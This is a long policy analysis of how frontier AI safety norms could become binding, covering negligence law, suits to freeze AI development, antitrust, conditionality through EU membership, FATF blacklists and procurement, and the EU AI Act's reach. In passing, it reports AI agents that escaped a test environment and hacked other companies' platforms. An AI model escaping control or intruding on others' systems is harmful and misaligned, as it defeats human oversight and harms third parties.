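The classic American case concerns the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 it and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Other tugs on the route had heard the navy's weather forecasts by radio and taken shelter, but the *Hooper* had no working receiver. Its owners could argue that most tugs had none either. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is good evidence of reasonable care, but that a whole industry may lag behind, and some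 precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

If a frontier developer publishes a safety framework and then skips one of its tests, an injured person can use the document to show that the company foresaw the danger and knew of a practical safeguard. A developer without a framework has to explain why it did less than its competitors. A company that follows industry practice can still lose in court if a cheap and effective precaution was available to the whole industry, as radio receivers were to the tugs.

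Negligence suits are a limited way to bring safety norms into law. American courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence but don't treat them as the legal standard, because otherwise the company with the strictest rules would face the greatest liability. Lawyers worried about liability may still make their company's safety framework vaguer. Negligence law also works through compensation, and no developer could pay for a true catastrophe. The plaintiffs in the Irreplaceable Education Fund case note that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk.

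Ordinary negligence suits against AI companies are already in court, mostly over chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself, accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, among other claims, according to MLex. Another plaintiff says that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions. She sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, which the company called "extremely serious and troubling", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, and she alleges that it then did nothing. If she proves that, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. A verdict in a case like this could lead every developer to act on warnings, but it would give them little guidance on testing whether a model helps with biological weapons.

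### Suing to stop harm that has not happened

A negligence suit requires an injury, which plaintiffs who want to prevent a disaster cannot wait for. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* examined in September 2026 whether anyone could sue before a disaster, and the lawyers consulted advised caution. At least two sets of plaintiffs are trying to bring such suits.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company (Fortune, 2026). The suit relies on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the Florida Department of Legal Affairs blames misrepresentations about ChatGPT for suicides and for helping mass shooters. The suit also asks the court to declare the marketing of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC, a privacy group. That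 September the state went further and requested an order that would stop OpenAI from building any new model unless outsiders supervise the work. If the judge agrees, independent evaluation, which governments have only recommended, would become a court-ordered duty for OpenAI.

The request was still pending in mid-November, when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) summarised it from a Reuters report. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. OpenAI's account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access, rather than to the lawsuit, and dates it from 20 September to 1 October. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October.

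The broader case began on 12 November 2026, when Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the defendants from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

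The plaintiffs use California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets plaintiffs base claims on violations of other laws. They call five practices unlawful: AI that improves itself, the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers or that can escape their developers' control. They also call the conduct a public nuisance. The hacking claim looks strongest because breaking into computers is already illegal. However, the laws against it usually require intent, and it isn't clear that a model's intent counts as its maker's. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so that claim depends on persuading a judge that the work is unfair or a nuisance.

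The defendants are likely to start by challenging the plaintiffs' standing, the right to bring the case at all. In American federal courts, a plaintiff who fears a future injury must generally show that it is "certainly impending", and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something. California's courts are less strict. Private plaintiffs under the state's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but the California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Swenson reports that the four groups make this claim, which probably helps explain why they sued in a state court. Standing is less of a problem for Florida's attorney general, because the state's law authorises him to enforce it without having been injured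 himself.

The plaintiffs must also prove causation by linking each company's conduct to the harm. If a terrorist misused a model to make a weapon, the defendants would blame the terrorist. The complaint opens with the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform, followed by alleged intrusions involving a university library and a state's vote-count data. These incidents help the plaintiffs because the models acted without an attacker. But a judge could respond with a narrower order, such as keeping cyberattack tests off the internet, without restricting development.

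To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs need a forecast of something much worse, so they quote the defendants. Altman said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Such remarks are good evidence that the companies knew of a risk but weaker evidence of its size, because they are guesses, and Altman went on to mention the great companies that would appear in the meantime. Urgenda had an IPCC range that governments had endorsed for years. It also asked for a percentage cut in emissions and let the government choose how to achieve it, whereas the San Francisco judge would have to define which models are too advanced and then supervise five of the richest companies in the world.

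The judge may also leave the matter to legislators, as California courts sometimes do when an unfair-competition claim raises complex questions of economic policy. But at a Federal Bar Association event, the chief judge of the federal district court in northern California wondered whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out how to regulate AI, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

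### Courts can block a norm as well

Opponents of a safety norm can sue too. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to strike down a California law that makes AI companies disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A developer could make a similar argument against the compulsory publication of safety frameworks, but it would be weaker because companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

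An antitrust suit is more awkward for safety campaigners because it targets the companies for agreeing with their position. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in the federal court for northern California. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would dictate. The four want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. Their lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if private, self-serving agreements control its safety.

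American antitrust law gives plaintiffs a useful precedent against safety agreements between competitors. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Companies may still set safety standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. A joint promise to improve products more slowly is harder to defend than a shared safety test.

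The subscribers must prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. They must also show a loss, but they mostly fear that future models will arrive later. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a similar group of ChatGPT users recently lost their antitrust claim against Microsoft, although the judge kept their other claims out of arbitration. Still, subscribers can point to the monthly fee they pay, which makes standing easier to argue for people who oppose a slowdown than for people who fear extinction.

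Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because company lawyers will want to approve every conversation with a rival. Amodei expected this and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. The subscribers say they don't object to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption, and the law protects such lobbying. Companies that slowed down because a federal statute required them to would have a far better defence than companies that agreed among themselves to do so.

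## Can governments make adoption a condition of money, trade or membership?

A government that wants others to adopt a norm can make money, trade, membership or contracts depend on it. Political scientists call this conditionality. The government doesn't have to change anyone's mind about the norm, provided the other side wants the reward more than it dislikes the rule. Campaigners, by contrast, have to convince people that a norm is right, and litigants have to convince a judge that the law already contains it.

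### The calculation behind a conditional offer

The standard account comes from research on how former communist countries adopted European Union law. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) describes a bargain in which the EU names its conditions and its reward, and the other government weighs the benefits against the burdens at home. If that government refuses, the EU usually just withholds the reward. Offers work better when the reward is large and available soon, the conditions are clear, the offer is credible and the domestic burden is low.

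Credibility involves both a promise and a threat. The government must believe that it will get the reward if it complies, and that it won't get the reward otherwise. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier give no formula, but their reasoning comes close to this one, in which a government adopts the rule if:

R × d^t × (p − q) > C

R is the value of the reward today, t is the number of years until it arrives, and d is the share of its value that survives each year of waiting. The chance of getting the reward is p for a government that complies and q for one that does not. C is the cost at home.

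Suppose joining a trading bloc is worth 100 units to a country, each year of delay reduces that value by a tenth, and meeting the conditions for membership costs 40 units.

| Situation | Wait (years) | Chance if it complies | Chance if it doesn't | Value of complying | Cost | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible offer | 5 | 90% | 10% | 47 | 40 | Yes |
| Distant reward | 10 | 90% | 10% | 28 | 40 | No |
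| Doubtful promise | 5 | 50% | 10% | 24 | 40 | No |
| Doubtful threat | 5 | 90% | 60% | 18 | 40 | No |
| Rule that could bring down the government | 5 | 90% | 10% | 47 | 60 | No |

The reward is the same in every row, so increasing it is only one way to fix a failing offer. Delivering it sooner or making the promise more credible may be cheaper. A country that expects to get the reward anyway gains little by complying, which is one reason it is hard to set conditions for a close ally.

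Strong blocs face a different problem. If the EU hardly needs a new member, candidates readily believe it would reject them, but they have reason to doubt it will ever admit them.

### What the EU got for membership

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the EU offered membership to ten former communist countries on condition that they adopt its rules. In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier reported on case studies across many policy areas and found that external incentives best explained the adoption of EU rules. Before the EU offered membership, governments adopted its rules selectively. Afterwards, its conditions became the main driver, and adoption depended mostly on whether governments believed the EU would admit them if they complied and exclude them if they didn't. The domestic downsides of adoption mattered mainly for the democratic conditions, because a ruling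 party could lose power by meeting them. Persuasion and voluntary copying explained adoption mostly where the EU had set no condition.

Turkey and Macedonia both made democratic progress as candidates for EU membership, then slid back once membership looked out of reach. Between 2005 and 2010 more than half of EU citizens opposed Turkish membership even if Turkey met the conditions, and vetoes froze about half of the negotiating chapters. Greece blocked talks with Macedonia from 2009 because of a dispute over Macedonia's name. Macedonia changed its name in 2019, but France and then Bulgaria held up the talks.

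The ten countries joined the EU in 2004 and 2007. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected them to comply less once they had gained the reward of membership, and that prediction was partly right.

New members generally kept complying with single market rules after they joined the EU. Between 2008 and 2015, most of them received fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than most of the old members, with Poland the main exception. Studies of how officials applied the rules in practice also did not find the new members generally worse. The European Commission could still take a government to court and seek fines, but the two scholars concede that their model does not explain so good a record. Countries that had set up specialised offices to handle EU law before joining did better afterwards, so some of the effect of the membership incentive lasted after they joined.

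Democracy fared worse. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and in Poland from 2015 concentrated power, and the EU could do little because every other member must agree before it can suspend a member's rights. When Hungary forced older judges to retire, the EU used its ordinary court procedure, and Hungary eventually gave way, but it compensated the judges instead of reinstating them. In 2020 the EU gave itself the power to withhold money from members that undermine the rule of law, and two years later it suspended about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary. Annual payments let the EU keep setting conditions after a country has joined, when it can no longer offer membership as a reward.

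EU candidates such as Albania and Montenegro must adopt the AI Act, along with the rest of EU law, before they can join. This makes AI safety rules a condition of membership, but neither country hosts a frontier developer.

### A blacklist that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force cannot offer most countries membership, has no legal power over them, and sets standards that are not binding. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits, and it took on the financing of terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) describes a staff of about 65 in Paris, 39 members, and nine regional bodies that extend its standards to more than 200 economies.

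Since February 2010 the task force has published the names of countries that fall short of its standards. Assessors from other governments grade each country's laws, and a country with too many failing grades is listed unless it improves in time. Most go on what bankers call the grey list, where they commit to reforms and are monitored more closely. The task force has called for active countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, according to a talk by the political scientist Julia Morse, published by the UCLA Burkle Center.

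Banks do most of the enforcing, as Morse explained. The law requires them to identify their customers and check riskier ones more closely, and regulators fine those that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion for breaching money-laundering rules and sanctions. Banks must decide for themselves which customers are risky, and the task force's list is a simple, respectable input for scoring them. Once a country is on the list, foreign banks delay its payments, charge more or end the relationship. Local banks then lobby their own government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pressed for reform.

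About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 did in 2015. Almost every country the task force listed had such a law within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Morse also calculates that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one, which probably compares the pace of adoption rather than the final shares. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, moved more slowly than many listed countries.

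Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listing a country makes non-compliance more costly because banks move their money elsewhere. The task force did not choose countries at random, so some of those it listed might have reformed anyway. Morse's best evidence against this is that the countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest.

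Economists disagree about how much grey-listing reduces the flow of money into a country. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate that it cuts inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They also find that countries recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list, which weakens the reward for complying. Estimates depend on which countries researchers include, and the fall in bank lending that Morse measured disappears in a larger sample. Fear of a loss may be enough to make conditions work, because a finance minister decides whether to comply before anyone knows how large the loss will be.

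Zerden regrets that Morse's book does not test whether the laws have reduced money laundering. Nershi (2024) reports that 96 per cent of states largely or fully comply with the demand to make money laundering a crime, but that data leaks have exposed major lapses in enforcement.

### Why poor states adopted laws they had little use for

By the mid-2000s more than 170 countries, many with hardly any financial industry to police, had adopted nearly identical rules against money laundering. In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), Jason Sharman doubted that these countries had learned from others' success, because the rules were expensive and nobody had good evidence that they worked.

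He attributed the spread of these rules to power, exercised in three ways. Blacklists coerced some governments. Others copied the rules because officials at international meetings had come to see them as something any respectable state has. Governments also competed for investors, and each feared looking suspicious beside a neighbour that had already adopted them. A government could therefore rationally pass a law that did nothing about crime at home.

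Small economies still face pressure to adopt rules they may not need. Morse gives the example of Fiji, which might reasonably ask why it needs elaborate laws if it has little financial crime. Listing can also do serious harm, and she notes that for a time no foreign bank would do business in Vanuatu or Nauru. AI norms could spread in the same way. A country with no frontier developers might copy a testing statute to reassure investors, then have to pay for an inspection office it doesn't need.

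A blacklist is also hard to copy. In February 2019 the European Commission published its own list of countries with weak controls, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The Saudi and American governments objected, and within a month the EU's member states unanimously rejected the list.

An AI version would need assessors whom governments trust and private companies with a reason to act on the results. Banks have that reason because regulators in New York and London can fine them. Cloud companies would be the closest equivalent for AI if the law required them to know their customers, as banks must. California's vetoed 2024 bill included this requirement, but the three state laws that followed do not.

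### How a voluntary framework became obligatory in Washington

Governments can also set conditions for their own departments and suppliers. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two American attempts to make voluntary standards mandatory.

The successful one began in 2013, when President Obama told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, to draw up a cybersecurity framework. NIST published it in 2014. The framework gave organisations a common vocabulary for managing the risk of cyberattacks, and a law Congress passed that year kept it voluntary.

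Existing requirements then drove much of the framework's adoption. An earlier law already required every federal agency to have an official responsible for information security and an annual audit by its inspector general. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the audit questions under the framework's five headings. This took no new law or money. Agencies began to organise their security work around the framework because their auditors used it.

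In 2017 an executive order by President Trump made the framework compulsory for agencies. Each had 90 days to report how it was managing its risks and carrying out the framework. The order held agency heads personally responsible, and the budget office could question or cut the technology budget of an agency that did badly.

Procurement rules required contractors to follow the NIST cybersecurity framework, and some private companies adopted it as their default. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah, among others, have since given companies a legal defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes follow a recognised standard such as NIST's. The framework itself is still voluntary for private operators of power grids and other infrastructure.

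The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration published in 2012, failed to become law. It set out seven rights over personal data as a voluntary code, and Obama said he would work with Congress to make them law. A draft bill in 2015 would have let the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce them, but nobody in Congress sponsored it. Companies called the bill a barrier to innovation, and consumer groups complained about its loopholes and its effect on stronger state laws.

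Liu blames a lack of leverage. The federal government did not buy from Facebook or fund its technology budget, so it had nothing to withhold and needed a statute. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the cybersecurity framework mostly bound the government itself. A president can order a department to adopt a standard, but imposing one on an industry that can lobby against it is much harder. Frontier AI falls between the two cases, since the federal government buys a lot of AI but is far from the developers' only customer.

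### Which levers exist for AI?

Several governments and businesses control things that AI developers or other countries want. In 2026 they attach many conditions to access, but few concern the safety of frontier models.

| Lever | Conditions that exist in 2026 | Conditions on frontier model safety |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and cloud computing | US licences that depend on the buyer's location and ownership | None in the newest rule |
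| Government contracts | US agencies must buy language models that meet rules on political neutrality | Proposed |
| Shared evaluation capacity | Voluntary testing agreements | Proposed |
| Insurance | Some cover for AI agents depends on passing an audit | Apparently none for training frontier models |
| Lending | Ordinary financial terms | Apparently only an idea |

Chips are the strongest of these levers, and the United States uses them to keep computing power from its rivals. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from renting American chips in third countries to evade export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence if they provide significant computing power to companies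 based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although qualifying buyers with an American parent company are exempt.

These licensing rules don't depend on how safely a company trains its models. Singapore signed the Call for Control on its first day, but a Singaporean company still needs a licence, while an American company in Singapore may not need one even if it skips its safety tests. Washington could add a safety condition, for instance by offering faster licences to countries that require testing and incident reporting. Renewing those licences each year would avoid the EU's problem of having only one reward to give. But the current administration has chosen voluntary testing for American companies, so it has little reason to demand more from foreign ones.

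Liu recommends using procurement, because companies value federal contracts for their prestige as well as the money. The June 2026 executive order gives officials up to 30 days to review models that companies volunteer. It rules out compulsory licensing, but that need not stop agencies from preferring suppliers that volunteer their models. President Trump's July 2025 order shows that contracts can include such a condition. It required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to write this into their contracts.

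Conditions on government money can strengthen or weaken safety norms, depending on what the government wants. The Department of War, for example, pressed Anthropic to drop the limits in its contract. Federal funding can also discourage state laws. In December 2025, Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a broadband fund.

Governments that have little money to offer could instead share their capacity to evaluate AI models. Few countries can test a frontier model, and those with good evaluators could limit their help to governments that agree to require testing and report incidents. The public repository promised in the Paris Call would help more countries, but nobody could withhold it from a government that breaks its promises. Evaluators could still set conditions on confidential help, such as early warnings or staff.

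Insurers already set some conditions. An American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers cover for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard. This condition affects businesses that use or sell agents, but not the training of frontier models. Traditional insurers have mostly moved towards excluding AI risks, which leaves them no reason to ask how well customers manage those risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

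Lenders could follow a precedent from project finance, where many large banks have required environmental and social assessments since 2003 for the dams and pipelines they fund. Data centres cost billions, so their lenders have similar power to set conditions. But a bank can check a dam's effect on a river more easily than it can check the safety of a training run, and a data centre may serve hundreds of customers who have nothing to do with frontier models.

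### Who could set conditions for the United States or China?

In the EU and the task force, rich states set conditions for states that depended on them. A safety condition for frontier AI would have to work in the opposite direction, because it would target the states that host the leading developers, and those states depend least on others. Zerden reports that at least eighteen official American allies have been on the grey list, so an alliance with the United States does not protect a country from the task force. But the pressure works through access to foreign banks, and the United States needs that access less than any country on the list does.

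A few smaller states supply things that American companies cannot easily replace. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI systems use, and the Dutch company ASML makes chip-printing machines. In theory these governments could let their companies sell only to buyers that accept independent testing, but an American official could safely assume that they were bluffing. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and the Dutch machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say over who can buy them. All three governments would also hurt their own biggest exporters. This matches the row of the table where the country expects to get the reward anyway.

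China has shown that it can put pressure on the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and that autumn the United States suspended a new export control and cut some tariffs in exchange for a pause in restrictions. But China was bargaining over trade. To use the same threat to spread an AI safety norm, it would have to value the norm enough to use its leverage on it, and accept similar checks on its own developers.

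The United States could offer to sell China better chips in return for verified testing. China would have good reasons to doubt the promise, since Washington restricts chips for military reasons that testing would not address, and a new president or Congress could cancel the deal. The offer is also becoming less valuable as Chinese companies develop their own chips. A reciprocal deal would need fewer promises, because each government could require testing only as long as the other did.

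Other countries may find it easier to set conditions for American companies than for the American government. The thirty or so governments that signed the Call for Control could agree to buy AI services only from developers that accept independent evaluation. This would reach Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call. The weakness is again credibility, since a ministry that depends on one company's model will not readily stop using it over a missed test. The signatories could make the threat more credible by applying the condition only to new contracts and qualifying a second supplier in advance. Their leverage would still be limited to their own purchases, unless the EU also applied the condition to its much larger private market. According to Schimmelfennig, *Europeanisation Beyond the Member States*, market power and EU-level regulation are the two most important sources of the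 EU's influence beyond its borders.

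## Can one large market set AI safety rules for companies everywhere?

Companies must follow the EU's rules to sell to its roughly 450 million consumers. Many then follow the same rules in the rest of the world, which Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012. The EU regulates its own market, without having to offer membership or threaten to blacklist anyone, and companies spread the rules because one version of a product is often cheaper than two.

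Apple has applied one EU requirement worldwide and another only in the EU. The EU required new phones to charge through a USB-C socket from the end of 2024, and Apple put the socket in its new iPhones everywhere, since a second design for other countries would have cost more than it saved. Another EU law made Apple let iPhone owners install apps from rival stores. In 2024 Apple allowed this only in the EU, which was possible because software can detect a phone's location.

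The USB-C socket is an example of the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply an EU rule abroad although no law there requires it. In the de jure form, other governments write the rule into their own law, as Saudi Arabia did with USB-C. Safety rules for frontier models could spread through companies as the socket did, unless companies apply them only in the EU, as with the app stores.

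### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that the effect depends on five conditions:

- Market size. Leaving the market must cost a company more than obeying its rules.
- Regulatory capacity. The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- Strict rules. A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the looser ones too, so a lenient market has little to export.
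- An inelastic target. The company must be unable to escape by moving. An investment fund can move its money to another country, but a phone maker cannot move Europe's consumers.
- Non-divisibility. A separate version for the strict market must cost more than applying the strict rule everywhere.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung used these conditions to forecast the reach of the AI Act two years before it became law. They point out that the cost of a separate version depends on when the two versions diverge. A rule that changes a basic feature early in development leads to what they call early forking, and the company then has to maintain two sets of technology. Adding a notice that only users in Europe see costs almost nothing.

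### Data protection as the model case

In 2019 Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen called for an AI version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, names California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's 2020 law as examples of the GDPR's influence. He explains that other countries wanted to meet the European standard so that personal data could keep flowing to and from the EU. The EU allows free transfers to countries whose data protection it considers adequate.

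Some of these governments copied less than they seemed to. Japan won the EU's approval in 2019 after adopting extra safeguards that applied only to data arriving from Europe. It is also doubtful that California copied the GDPR. Its law lets people opt out of the sale of their data, whereas the GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, before they use the data. The campaign for California's law began with a ballot proposal by a local property developer.

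Companies differed in whether they extended GDPR protections beyond Europe. Crum credits Apple and Google with applying GDPR standards worldwide, and Microsoft extended the law's main rights to all its customers. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one a month before the GDPR took effect, so European regulators could not protect them. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites and found that sites cut their connections to outside technology providers after the law took effect, including sites the law did not bind. The data cover only the first six months.

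Companies have since become more willing to offer different versions of their products in different markets. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes American firms that redesigned only their European services or challenged EU rules in court. In 2023, for example, Meta offered Europeans a paid, ad-free version of Facebook instead of changing how it handles data everywhere.

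### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act covers uses of AI from toys to border control, and only a short part of it concerns general-purpose models. Their developers must document each model, explain it to the businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

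The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act's threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules say in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

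Those rules form one of three chapters in a Code of Practice that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies have to show it in some other way.

A signatory to the safety chapter must write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, explains which risks the company will accept and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It must run lighter tests during development and a full assessment before it puts the model on the European market. It must pay particular attention to four dangers, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe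 or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

The Code is more useful than California's law for incidents like the break-ins of 2026. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is injured. They must also decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four such responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

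However, each company still proposes its own risk tiers and judges whether a risk is acceptable, as it does under the American laws. Unlike under those laws, a regulator receives the company's reasoning and can reject it.

### Who signed, and when enforcement began

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticized the rest of the code as "overreach". Neither list includes a Chinese developer.

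Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta must still obey the Act if it offers its models in the EU. Google signed the Code but did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, perhaps because signing the Code makes it easier to comply with the Act.

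The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market have until 2027 to comply, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* by SCL, a British association of technology lawyers. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

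The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). It was still asking questions in late November (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). We will learn more about the EU's power over frontier developers from these cases than from the signatures, because signing required little of the companies.

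EU legislators have meanwhile relaxed other parts of the Act. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that a set of 2026 amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products are postponed to August 2028. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice. The duties for frontier models kept their original dates.

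### Which conditions do frontier models meet?

Europe is a large market for AI, and the leading American developers have so far chosen to obey its rules instead of leaving. OpenAI supplies its models there through an Irish company. But the EU can use its market to influence these companies only while the US government lets them sell there. Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in June 2026 because of US export controls, not European rules.

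The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is less certain. The safety chapter's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They admired the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce but pays technical experts unusually well and recruits them quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, so this failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the next case.

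Some American states are stricter than the EU on particular points. New York sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the United States would legislate more strictly than the EU, and the federal government has not, but companies that follow the Code will not automatically satisfy every state.

Frontier companies cannot avoid the Act by moving, because it applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market. They might avoid it by not releasing a model, but using an unreleased model for their own research could create some of the risks of losing control. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that developers cannot assume such models are outside the Act. The explanatory text at the start of the Act excludes models used for purely internal work only if they are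 not essential to a service the company provides and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers contest the Act's reach in the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a court may eventually decide the question.

### Can a developer make a separate European version?

Training a second frontier model for Europe would be absurdly expensive, so developers train one and sell it everywhere. But much of what makes a model safe happens after training, and a developer can change it from country to country. The duties therefore differ in how far they are likely to travel:

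| Duty in the EU | How a company could confine it to Europe | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Release the model elsewhere first | Worldwide, if the company releases everywhere at once |
| Protecting the model from theft | Guard copies less well elsewhere, although a thief needs only one | Worldwide |
| Safety framework and summary of training data | Write them only for European authorities | Anyone can read what the company publishes |
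| Incident reporting | Report only to the AI Office | Europe |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Check where the user is | Europe only, if the company chooses |
| Withdrawing a model | Block European users | Europe |

Testing is the most promising kind of rule for one market to spread to others. A model that can help design a biological weapon in Paris can also do so in Nairobi, so a developer that tests its model to meet European rules learns about the danger everywhere. But the European Commission cannot order the developer to add safeguards outside Europe, so the developer is still free to ignore the result there.

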